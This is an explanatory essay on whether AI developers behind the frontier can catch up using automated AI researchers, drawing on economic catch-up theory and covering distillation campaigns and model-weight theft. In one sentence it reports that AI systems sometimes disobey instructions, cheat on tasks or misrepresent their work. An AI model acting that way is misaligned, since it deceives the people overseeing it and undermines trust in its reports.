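# The advantage of backwardness in AI research: automated researchers working behind the frontier

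## The advantage of backwardness and the follower it is applied to

The advantage of backwardness is an idea from economic history. A country whose industry trails the world's best can sometimes grow faster than the countries ahead of it, because adopting existing machines and methods is quicker than inventing them. Alexander Gerschenkron, an economic historian at Harvard, gave the idea its classic form in the 1950s, with Germany and Russia among his main cases. Economists have since written it as an equation, tested it on more than a century of national statistics and argued over how often it holds.

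AI developers also stand at different distances from a frontier, and a method that improves one developer's models could improve another's, so it is a reasonable guess that the idea applies to them too. Their case is unusual because AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. A poor country had to train its engineers over a generation, but a developer behind the frontier may soon be able to put a very large number of artificial researchers to work on catching up. Those researchers might close the distance quickly, or they might spend most of their effort rediscovering what the leader found a year earlier.

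### The leader, the follower and the automated researcher

The leader is the developer with the most capable AI systems and the largest stock of working techniques. A follower is a developer with a smaller stock. A technique is any method that yields a more capable model for the same compute (computing power), such as a change in the model's architecture, a training recipe, a way of choosing or generating data, or an optimisation of the code. The gap is the difference between their capabilities or techniques on a given date. The lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level.

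An automated researcher is an AI system that proposes, runs and interprets AI research experiments with little human help. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report based on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides this work into scientists' tasks and engineers' tasks. Scientists' tasks include forming hypotheses, designing experiments, interpreting odd results and deciding which ideas deserve compute. Engineers' tasks include writing the code for an experiment, keeping it running, fixing bugs and assembling datasets. At the time of the workshop, AI systems were most useful for engineering tasks, above all coding.

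A year later, AI systems were doing much more. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that research staff at leading companies now delegate core tasks to teams of AI systems, and that some delegate all of their coding. By Anthropic's own account, AI systems completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from about 1% early in the year, and wrote over 80% of its approved code by May. OpenAI's statement, as quoted in the paper, gives no percentage but describes AI assistance in practically all parts of the company and code-executing agents working on training, evaluating and securing future models.

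All of this is self-reported. Toner and colleagues complained in January that public evidence on the subject depends almost wholly on what companies choose to release, and Chan and colleagues still find the reporting uneven. They also report that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their own work, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

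The fully automated researcher is therefore still a projection. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Most expected AI to progress gradually from tools that speed up a human, to systems that handle sub-tasks under human direction, to systems that complete whole research cycles alone. Anthropic's 26% belongs somewhere in the middle of that progression.

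In the research loop, better AI systems do more AI research, which yields better AI systems. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at running costs like today's, a single frontier developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. They focus mainly on the leading developer, but they also warn that a state could use the loop to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and they suggest that the spread of capability to others might help preserve a balance. How long a lead would last depends partly on how fast a follower can move with its own automated researchers.

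A follower can get automated researchers in three ways. It can build them, in which case it has already made some progress on its own. It can download them if another developer has released a model with open weights, meaning that the developer has published the trained model's numerical parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run it. Or it can steal them by copying weights that the leader meant to keep private.

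Renting the leader's best model is a less dependable option. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected the leading companies to keep research-capable models for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. The most common reason, which came up in 12 of the 25 interviews, was that a company that sells a model able to do AI research speeds up its rivals. Some also feared distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In ten interviews, people mentioned a pressure to release such models, the companies' need for revenue and investors. The sample is small (the interviewers invited 182 people), and ten of the 25 participants were recruited through referrals and personal networks, but a follower would still be unwise to count on access to the leader's best model.

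How a developer gets its automated researcher affects how closely the researcher's skill matches the developer's own techniques. If the developer builds the researcher itself, the two advance together. If it downloads or steals one, it can acquire in a day a researcher well beyond anything its own methods would have produced. A thief might briefly be close to the frontier in capability but could remain almost as far behind as before in knowing how to train the next model.

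### Gerschenkron's thesis

Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, whose title essay first appeared in 1952, considered Marx's dictum that the industrial country shows the less developed one its own future to be half true. Germany did broadly follow England's earlier path, but a backward country's industrialisation could differ from England's in speed and character because the country was backward.

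The claim about speed is the most relevant to AI. Barsby (1969) restates it in *Economic Backwardness and the Characteristics of Development*: the further behind a European country was on the eve of its "great spurt" of industrialisation, the faster its manufacturing grew afterwards. A wider gap only makes a faster spurt possible, since a country could stay behind the frontier for a very long time without a spurt starting.

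Fishlow (2003), in *Alexander Gerschenkron*, a review essay on the book, explains what starts the spurt. People in the backward country can see what industry has done elsewhere, and the contrast with their own stagnation creates political tension. The tension produces new institutions that substitute for the preconditions the country lacks, such as accumulated capital, skilled labour and entrepreneurs. England, which started first, could rely on the market. German industry lacked the capital it needed, and large banks supplied it. Russia was even further behind, so the state had to step in directly.

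The more backward a country was, the more it relied on borrowed advanced technology, the larger its plants and firms were, and the more it favoured capital-intensive methods over labour-intensive ones. Its government also used more coercion to hold down consumption and raise saving. The latecomer started with the leader's current machinery and built unusual institutions around it, rather than retracing the leader's path faster.

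Substitution is the part of the thesis that fits automated researchers best. A follower with few experienced researchers can use automated ones instead, much as German firms used bank credit in place of capital they had not accumulated. This helps with the shortage of research staff, but not with shortages of chips or training data, which a follower may also face.

Fishlow's reservations matter as much as the thesis. Gerschenkron drew his theory mostly from countries that did eventually industrialise, so it gives a poor idea of how often backwardness leads to no spurt. He treated Austria as a failure, but failure was not central to his theory. Fishlow also thinks Gerschenkron gave too little attention to the domestic interests that compete to control an interventionist state. Fishlow warns that an advantage in one historical setting can readily become a disadvantage in another.

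### Social capability and the record of convergence

Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, explained the mechanism more plainly than Gerschenkron had, and then qualified it. Suppose two countries each replace a worn-out machine with the best one available. The leader's old machine was the best in existence when the leader bought it, so the leader gains only the progress made since then. The follower's old machine was already obsolete when the follower bought it, so the follower gains that same progress plus all the years by which it was already behind. A larger technological gap therefore allows a larger leap, but each leap narrows the gap and leaves less room for the next.

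Abramovitz qualified the advantage of backwardness by arguing that whatever kept a country from developing good methods in the past will often keep it from using other people's good methods now. He called what such countries lack "social capability", a term he took from Kazushi Ohkawa and Henry Rosovsky's work on Japan. It covers technical competence, which years of schooling roughly measure, and institutions such as firms that can manage large enterprises, a financial system that can fund them, and markets open to newcomers. He wrote that a country's potential for rapid growth is strongest when it is "technologically backward but socially advanced". He admitted that nobody knows exactly what social capability is or how to measure it.

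Economists now often use the term absorptive capacity, which for an AI developer means the skills, compute and data it needs before it can use an outside technique. In skill at least, a follower that has just downloaded a strong research model looks much like Abramovitz's favourable case, since it has old techniques but a very able staff.

Abramovitz checked the hypothesis against Angus Maddison's estimates of output per hour worked in 16 industrialised countries from 1870 to 1979. He ranked the countries by their starting level and by their later growth, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of −1 would mean that the less productive a country was at the start, the faster it grew. The correlation was −0.97 over the whole period, but it varied widely within it. It was only −0.32 for 1870–1890, and for 1938–1950, which included the Second World War, it was +0.48, meaning that the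 countries that were ahead tended to pull further ahead. It reached −0.90 in 1960–1973 and then weakened to −0.13 in 1973–1979. Abramovitz concluded that convergence was markedly strong only in the quarter-century after the war. His sample also includes only countries that had industrialised by the time he wrote, so it leaves out most of those that did not catch up.

The evidence is much weaker when the rest of the world is included. Kremer, Willis and You, in *Converging to Convergence*, recall that tests in the 1990s found little sign of poor countries catching up since the 1960s. With another 25 years of data, they find a trend towards convergence from 1990 and actual convergence from 2000, which they attribute both to faster growth among the followers and to slower growth at the frontier. Patel, Subramanian and Sandefur (2021), in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, date the turn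 to the mid-1990s, describe the catching up as slow, and attribute it mainly to faster growth in poorer countries. Verma (2024), in *Revisiting Global Income Convergence in the 21st Century*, separates capital from total factor productivity, which is the part of output that capital and labour do not account for and the closest thing in national statistics to a measure of a country's stock of techniques. Between 1980 and 2000, poorer countries were catching up in physical and human capital but falling further behind in productivity, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The later convergence has not proved secure either. Imam and Temple (2025), in *Growth, Interrupted*, attribute part of the good performance of the early 2000s to fewer and shorter crises, and think that the shocks after 2020 have probably slowed convergence. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) reports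 that developing economies other than China and India are on course for nearly a decade of lost convergence. Backwardness on its own has been a weak predictor of fast growth for most countries in most decades.

### The catch-up equation

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, had put the idea into mathematics twenty years before Abramovitz wrote. They were interested in education. American farmers with more schooling tended to adopt productive innovations earlier, and Nelson and Phelps thought the reason was that these farmers could better tell promising ideas from bad ones. A farmer who could make less of the technical journals was prudent to wait until a more educated friend had tried the thing with success. (They conceded that some of the correlation might be spurious, since prosperous and progressive farming families also pay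 for more schooling.)

In their simplest model, the follower uses the best technology that was available a fixed number of years ago, and more education shortens this lag. They found this unsatisfactory, partly because the lag doesn't depend on how much profitable technique is unused. In their second model, adoption depends on the gap between the leader's stock of techniques, T, and the follower's, A. The follower absorbs the gap, T − A, at a rate c, the speed of adoption, which rises with the follower's skill. Dividing by A gives the follower's growth rate, c(T/A − 1).

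Nelson and Phelps's follower does no research of its own. Later economists added a term for that. If g is the growth that the follower gets from its own research, then

follower's growth = g + c(T/A − 1)

The ratio T/A measures the gap between the two stocks. When it equals 1, the follower has nothing to adopt and grows at g alone.

As an example with invented numbers, let g = 0.2 and c = 0.4, and let the leader's stock grow at 0.6 a year. (These are continuous rates, so growth of 0.6 multiplies a stock by about 1.8 over twelve months.) If the leader starts with four times the follower's stock, the follower initially grows at 0.2 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.4, more than twice the leader's rate, but it does not sustain that rate for long.

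| Years from the start | Ratio T/A | Follower's growth rate | Of which adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 2.58 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 2.22 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Long run | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The advantage fades because it comes from the gap. Growth from the follower's own research stays at 0.2. All of the extra speed comes from adoption, which slows as the stock of unadopted techniques shrinks relative to what the follower already has. The last column shows Abramovitz's self-limiting process, with more than two thirds of the reduction in the gap happening in the first year.

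Why does the ratio stop at 2 and not go on to 1? The follower's own research falls short of the leader's pace by 0.4 a year, and adoption has to make up the difference. Adoption supplies 0.4 only if the leader has twice the follower's stock. If a lucky break brought the ratio down to 1.5, the follower would grow at 0.4 and slip back. If a setback pushed it up to 3, the follower would grow at 1.0 and recover. More generally, for a leader growing at rate λ and a follower whose own research is slower than that, the ratio settles at

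T/A = 1 + (λ − g)/c

When g is zero, this is Nelson and Phelps's result that the lasting gap equals the leader's growth rate divided by the speed of adoption. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, find the same pattern in a much more elaborate model of firms that adopt technology from the world frontier. Every country ends up growing at the frontier's rate. A country that grew more slowly would fall behind until adoption became easy again, and one that grew faster would run out of technology to adopt. Education, institutions and credit markets determine how far behind a country settles, but not its long-run growth rate.

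The gap in the same example can also be measured in time. A leader growing at 0.6 takes about 28 months to quadruple its stock and about 14 to double it, so the follower's lag falls from 28 months to 14. If the leader speeds up to 1.2 and nothing changes on the follower's side, the ratio settles at 3.5, a much wider gap, but the lag is about 12.5 months, slightly shorter than before. A follower can therefore fall further behind in techniques while its lag in months holds steady or even shrinks, which matters for anyone who measures AI developers' progress in months.

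Applied to AI, the equation has at least two weak points. First, it makes the follower's growth rise without limit as the gap widens, though a follower too far behind may be unable to use the leader's techniques at all. Second, T has a somewhat different meaning than it had in 1966, when Nelson and Phelps used it for the body of techniques available to anyone able to apply them. Their farmers heard about innovations from the Department of Agriculture, farm journals, the radio and companies with seed and equipment to sell, all of which had reason to spread the news. The leader in AI has reason to keep its most valuable methods secret. When T is one company's private stock, c has to represent both how well the follower can use a technique it learns about and how much it learns in the first place. Transfer, which means knowledge of the leader's techniques reaching the follower by any route,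 might be very low even for a highly skilled follower.

It therefore matters a great deal which term automated researchers raise. For the follower that starts with a quarter of the leader's stock, doubling the speed of adoption from 0.4 to 0.8 raises initial growth from 1.4 to 2.6. Doubling the yield of its own research from 0.2 to 0.4, with adoption unchanged, raises initial growth only to 1.6. In both cases, the leader's stock eventually settles at 1.5 times the follower's. But the ratio falls from 4 to 2 in about nine months with faster adoption, compared with about eighteen months with the higher research yield. In a field that moves as quickly as AI, that nine-month difference could easily determine who has the better system at a critical time.

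The equation also leaves out what the follower's own research consists of. For a developer well behind the frontier, much of it is likely to be rediscovery, which means finding through its own experiments a technique the leader already has. Rediscovery adds to the follower's stock, but the equation doesn't specify whether it takes nearly as much work as the original discovery or only a small fraction of that work.

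A follower that starts running an automated researcher immediately gains skill, but still has only the techniques it had before. Does the added skill speed the follower up, or does a very capable workforce end up repeating work that others have already done?

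## What a follower learns from the leader and what it must find again

Automated researchers have less to rediscover when more of the leader's knowledge reaches the follower by other means. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, divides what a frontier AI developer has to protect into its trained models and the three inputs used to make them: algorithms, data and hardware. Her category of algorithms includes model architectures, training recipes (the steps that optimise a model), small pieces of practical know-how and new research ideas. She says an algorithmic secret often fits in a few sentences, and sometimes in one.

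The list also includes two items that look less like trade secrets. One is the leader's record of failed experiments, which its researchers use to avoid repeating them. The other is the infrastructure software that runs experiments and keeps a large training run going across thousands of chips. No route of transfer gives a follower everything, and some give it a great deal of capability but hardly any technique.

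### Published papers and open weights

Some of the leader's knowledge is public. Google researchers published the Transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, in 2017. Followers publish too. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, points to two techniques from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. MLA reduces the memory a model needs while running, and GRPO reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, in which successful attempts become more likely).

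A paper gives the follower an idea and some evidence that it works. It usually leaves out the training data and many of the settings, and because researchers mostly publish what succeeded, a reader learns little about what failed. Epoch AI notes that the large companies still follow the academic literature and can copy from an open model as easily as anyone else. A published technique therefore narrows the gap only if the leader already had it, because both developers can adopt a technique that is new to them.

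Open weights give the follower a working model, which it can run, modify and use as an automated researcher. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026. The follower can also lawfully train its own model on their outputs. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an article by the investor Sequoia Capital, gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American company that did the initial training of its Inkling model independently but began the next stage with synthetic data from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

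A follower can't count on this supply of open models, however. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, observes that Chinese developers seem to be keeping their best models proprietary. Companies have also changed course. Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success, while Meta argued for open models in 2024 and later appeared to retreat.

### Researchers who change employer

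According to Toner, algorithmic secrets often spread when people who know them change jobs. Someone who has worked for the leader may know things seldom found in papers, such as which published ideas the leader actually uses, which ones it tried and dropped, and how large an experiment has to be before the result means anything.

People also move towards the leader. Epoch AI mentions researchers leaving OpenAI for Mistral, a French company with much less compute, but also others moving steadily from universities to the richest companies. It estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and guesses that pay is one reason most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. The leader may well gain as much from these moves as it loses.

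A new employee arrives without the old employer's code, data or chips. They know the part of the system they worked on, and that knowledge starts to go out of date the day they leave.

Automation could reduce what a follower learns from the leader's former employees. If AI systems run most of the leader's experiments, fewer employees will know in detail why a recipe works, so the leader will lose less when one leaves. The know-how would then be in code, experiment logs and perhaps the AI systems themselves, so stealing these would be more serious.

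### The knowledge that a result is possible

Sometimes the follower learns only that something works. After one developer's breakthrough, others realise that they can do it too and put a lot of effort into reimplementing it, which Epoch AI calls a "four minute mile" effect. Knowing what worked is useful because research compute is scarce. A developer with twenty plausible directions has to spread its experiments thinly and may drop the right one after an early failure. Once it knows which direction worked for another developer, it can concentrate its compute there and keep going when the first attempts fail.

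One of Epoch AI's examples is a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information about it.

The other example is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI showed the first of them, o1, in September 2024. It said that o1 had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, but it kept the method to itself. DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 followed in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, against perhaps ten times as many for o1. (It calls the figure for o1 a speculative guess, since it assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and spent relatively little on the later training.)

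DeepSeek may have had more than a demonstration to work from, so R1 is weaker evidence than it seems that a follower can rediscover a major technique in four months with little else. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The advisory describes DeepSeek as running organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models from late 2024, before R1 came out, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. If that is right, DeepSeek had both the news about o1 and a supply of the leaders' outputs during those four months, and nobody outside DeepSeek can say how much each contributed.

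Some developers were certainly training on o1's answers that early. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 of them, translating them with another OpenAI model, and training an Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples. A Reuters investigation in The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, reports this case.

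Distillation aside, DeepSeek already had part of what it needed for R1 when o1 appeared. It had published GRPO, the reinforcement learning method it later used for R1, in February 2024, seven months earlier.

Kimi k1.5 is a somewhat cleaner case because the advisory, as The Next Web summarises it, dates Moonshot's campaigns from the middle of 2025, well after k1.5, though that doesn't rule out earlier ones. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from users, so even a developer with many of its answers would have needed a way to train a model to produce its own reasoning. The demonstration probably saved these developers a good deal of searching, and they probably did real research to use it.

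Followers still have much research to do after hearing such news. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu, two more Chinese developers, spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. If knowing the leader's results were enough, they could skip most of those experiments.

### Distillation

Developers routinely distil their own models, training a smaller, cheaper student model on the answers of a larger teacher model. Google researchers created the original technique in 2015 for image and speech recognition, and Toner explains that developers now commonly use distillation to generate training data.

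Distillation saves the follower a search that takes a lot of computing power. A developer at the frontier has no better model to learn from, so it relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error. According to the Hindustan Times, this now takes more than half of American AI companies' computing resources, up from a twentieth in early 2024. The follower can train its student model on the successful answers that the teacher model has already found, and often on the working that led to them.

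OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competing models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) named seven developers and gave counts for five of them, totaling about 190 million exchanges.

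| Developer | Exchanges, February disclosure | Exchanges, September disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
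| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Named without a count |
| SenseTime | Not named | Named without a count |

The periods differ and the counts include only what Anthropic detected, so the two columns don't give a growth rate. The speed of the transfer is easier to see. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A distiller can start learning from a new model the day after its release, while researchers who change employers bring knowledge that may be months old.

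Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and in *2028* it lobbies for tighter export controls against them. Other American companies have made similar complaints. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports a letter from OpenAI to Congress about DeepSeek and a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that Google detected against Gemini. The article also says that the American companies face accusations of using other people's work without permission, and that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case about pirated books.

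Reuters's November 2026 investigation is more independent. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents, and concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. The government documents encourage distillation in general but do not instruct companies to distil American models. Much of this material is openly published research, so it supports the claim that the practice is widespread but is not evidence for or against the claims about fraudulent accounts.

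A US official told Reuters that, at meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard way of developing AI and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry has rejected the charge of industrial-scale distillation as baseless in fact and in law. The legality of a particular campaign doesn't affect how much the student model learned from it.

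Estimates of how much students learn from distillation vary a lot. The American advisory calls it the core of how the six companies build their models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations said engineering, algorithms, data and model design matter just as much. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the only factor or even the main one. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert judges the impact of the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February to be very mixed. He adds that it is hard to know what else the same developers collected undetected.

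Benchmarks show part of what a follower learns from the leader. DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 71.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Student models trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6% and 62.1% with 32 billion parameters, but only 28.9% and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. Epoch AI, which collected these results, thinks distillation could cut the compute a follower needs several-fold across a broad range of skills, but probably not tenfold, which is roughly the compute disadvantage it was trying to explain. It also thinks distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in general use. Even the White House, in its memo on the subject, claims only that such copies match the originals on select benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*.

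The volume of data doesn't seem to limit the effect. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) were enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

Chinese AI is about three to six months behind the best American models, the Hindustan Times reports, and Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. If he is right, Chinese developers would still be less than a year behind without it, which is hard to reconcile with the view that distillation is the core of what they do. The newspaper doesn't explain how Khan reached his estimate, so it is better to treat it as an informed guess.

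Distillation transfers capability without the technique that produced it. The student model learns to answer as the teacher does, but its developer doesn't learn what problems the leader set in reinforcement learning, how it scored the attempts or how it kept the training stable. Epoch AI expects followers to need their own reinforcement learning, and the infrastructure for it, whatever they distil. Researchers at Chinese developers told the Hindustan Times that the research loop may also rely on sophisticated infrastructure that distillers will not have. Such doubts are part of why ByteDance has decided not to distil outside models. Distillation can therefore make a follower's models look much closer to the leader's while T/A, the ratio between their stocks of techniques in the catch-up equation, barely changes.

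Access to the leader's model also gives the follower skilled research labour, which can help it find its own techniques and adopt those it hears about. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude to help build its internal infrastructure and reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks used to train a model) and to advance research on model architecture. SenseTime used it to write software and monitor training runs. None of this requires Claude to have access to Anthropic's secrets.

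The leader has some control over this route. Anthropic says its latest measures have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, at a possible cost of 5 to 7% of its revenue. It also says the effect may not last.

### Stolen weights

The weights of a leading model probably fill a file of several terabytes. Toner considers them a frontier company's crown jewels, because a thief would get the model's capabilities without needing the team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it.

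The file also reveals most of the architecture. The weights are stored in arrays, whose number and dimensions show how many layers the model has, how wide they are and whether it splits its work among specialised sub-networks. The dimensions don't show a few details, such as exactly how the model tracks word order, but an engineer could try the plausible options and see which one produced sensible text.

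The weights contain little of the rest of the leader's knowledge. They don't include the software that ran the training, or the training data apart from passages the model happens to have memorised. They also don't show the order of the data, how the leader changed the learning rate during training, what it rewarded in reinforcement learning, or which designs it tried and rejected. A developer who downloads an open-weight model has the same gaps to fill unless the model's maker publishes the missing parts separately.

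However, a thief would have an automated researcher to help fill in those blanks. It could run as many copies as its chips allowed, and the leader could no longer monitor their use or cut off access. How much information does the stolen model contain about the methods of the company that made it?

A follower may learn very little about the leader's methods by asking the leader's model. A model doesn't remember its training the way a person remembers school. It can report the learning rate or the mix of data only if its training data included documents that mention them. If the leader keeps its internal documents out of the data, the model will be about as informative on the leader's methods as a well-read outsider, and it will have no information about techniques the leader found after the training ended.

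But a leader that wants a better automated researcher has good reason to train it on internal code, experiment logs and research discussions, because little else shows how frontier research is actually done. The weights would then contain some of the leader's secrets. The model might recall them incompletely and mix them with plausible inventions, so a thief would have to test its suggestions, but testing a specific suggestion is usually easier than coming up with it. Even a model that had never seen such documents might have learned a good sense of what to try first by practising on the leader's research problems. How much a leader trains its model in these ways could easily determine whether a stolen researcher starts from the leader's techniques or the thief's, but leading developers have little reason to disclose it.

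None of the thefts from top AI companies that Toner listed in April 2026 involved model weights. Weights may still have been stolen, because her list would not include a theft that nobody noticed or that the victim kept quiet about. She also cites a 2024 RAND study that found many areas where frontier companies could improve their security immediately.

### Stolen code and research notes

The thefts on her list are of other things. In 2023 an intruder took information from OpenAI's internal communications about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a US court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of taking large volumes of confidential material in 2022 and 2023, much of it about Google's AI chips. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training datasets to leading American developers. (Chip designs are of limited use to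 a thief without access to a leading-edge factory, Toner adds, and nearly all of those belong to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.)

Code and notes contain much of the information that is missing from the weights. The code shows how the leader prepares its data, runs reinforcement learning and recovers from hardware failures. The notes are likely to include failed experiments, which the follower can learn about from almost no other source except former employees. For a developer that already has a capable automated researcher, a good set of notes could be more useful than a better model, because the researcher can learn from them what to try next and what to avoid.

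Automated researchers probably make this kind of material more useful. A human team with a rival's entire codebase might need months to understand it and adapt it to different chips. AI systems that already write most of a developer's code could do much of that work faster. This would raise c, the speed of adoption in Nelson and Phelps's equation.

Even a complete set would not include the datasets themselves, which are far too large to keep with the code, or the compute to repeat the work. It would also describe the leader's methods only as they were on the day of the theft. The follower would have to make the leader's later discoveries for itself or wait for another transfer.

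| Route | What reaches the follower | What it still has to find or build |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | The idea, and some evidence that it works | Data, many settings, the failures, anything the leader keeps secret |
| Open weights | A working model, its architecture, a lawful teacher | Training data, recipe, failed experiments and infrastructure, unless the maker publishes them |
| Researchers who change employer | Practical know-how, priorities, some of the failures | Code and data, work outside the person's own area, everything since they left |
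| Knowledge that a result is possible | A direction worth concentrating on | The method itself |
| Distillation | Much of the teacher's behaviour, as training data | The techniques behind that behaviour, the reinforcement learning set-up |
| Stolen weights | The leader's model as a working researcher, most of the architecture | Training data, recipe, failed experiments and infrastructure, except for whatever the model happens to know |
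| Stolen code and research notes | Recipes, infrastructure software, the record of failures | Datasets, a trained model, later discoveries |

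## What it costs to rediscover a technique

A follower has to rediscover whatever it can't get from the leader. The resources this takes depend on how much of the leader's work it has to repeat, and outside knowledge lets it skip only some of that work.

### The steps of a discovery

Finding a technique usually takes five steps: choosing a direction, generating candidates, testing them, building the ones that work, and checking them at scale. Suppose a developer wants better models from the same compute. It might choose to work on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, rather than the architecture or the data. Its researchers think of new rules for adjusting the weights and test each one by training a small model with it. Most are no better than the old rule. When a rule does work, engineers write a version that runs fast on thousands of chips and fits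 the rest of the training software. Finally, the developer tries the rule on a much larger model, because a gain in a small model sometimes disappears in a large one.

Outside knowledge shortens the first three steps. A follower that hears somebody has a much better optimiser knows which direction to pursue. A rumour about how the optimiser works shortens the list of candidates, so the follower has fewer tests to run. Knowing what failed is just as useful, because a follower that can rule out 80 of 100 ideas has 20 left to test, the same number as if it had been told the answer was among those 20.

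Building a technique takes a follower nearly as much work as it took the leader, unless the follower has a detailed description or the leader's code. Even then, it has to adapt the technique to its own software and chips. However much the follower knows, it still has to do a final check, because its data and models differ from the leader's and a technique that works in one set-up can fail in another.

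### A worked example

Suppose there are 100 candidate techniques and five of them work. Testing a candidate takes 1 unit of compute and staff time combined, and building and checking one that works takes 3. The leader doesn't know which candidates work, or how many, so it tests all 100 and then builds the five, using 100 + 5 × 3 = 115 units. A follower with no information also uses 115. A follower that knows the five are among a particular 20 candidates uses 20 + 15 = 35. A follower that knows exactly which five work still tests each of them once to make sure they work in its own set-up, so it uses 5 + 15 = 20.

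The time saved can be quite different. Suppose a test takes a week, building and checking take three more, and the developer's chips can run either five or 100 jobs at once.

| What the developer knows at the start | Tests | Building and checking | Total cost | Weeks, with room for 5 jobs | Weeks, with room for 100 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 15 | 115 | 23 | 4 |
| Which 20 candidates contain the five | 20 | 15 | 35 | 7 | 4 |
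| Which five work | 5 | 15 | 20 | 4 | 4 |

Most of the saving comes from the vaguer information. Narrowing the field from 100 candidates to 20 saves 80 units, and learning the exact answer saves only 15 more. A developer with enough compute to run 100 jobs at once finishes in four weeks however little it knows, so information saves time only when compute is scarce. Followers usually have less compute than the leader, so the same information is more valuable to them.

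Gaps in the information greatly increase the effort required. If the list of 20 contains only four of the five techniques, and the follower knows that one is missing, it will test about 40 of the other 80 candidates on average before it finds the last one. This raises its total effort from 35 to about 75, and the fifth technique takes more effort than the first four together.

In the catch-up equation, a follower that uses the full 115 grows only through its own research, g. Adoption adds to growth only because a follower with information can get the same techniques with 35 or 20.

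### What imitation costs in industry

Economists have measured how much cheaper it is to imitate a product than to invent it. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981), in *Imitation Costs and Patents*, used data from firms to study the cost and time of legally imitating 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long (Mansfield 1984, *R&D and Innovation*).

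The cost includes applied research, prototypes, plant and equipment, the start of manufacturing and marketing, and any work needed to invent around a patent. The time runs from the imitator's first applied research to the day its product went on sale. This excludes the months or years before the imitator decided to act, so the full lag behind the innovator could be much longer.

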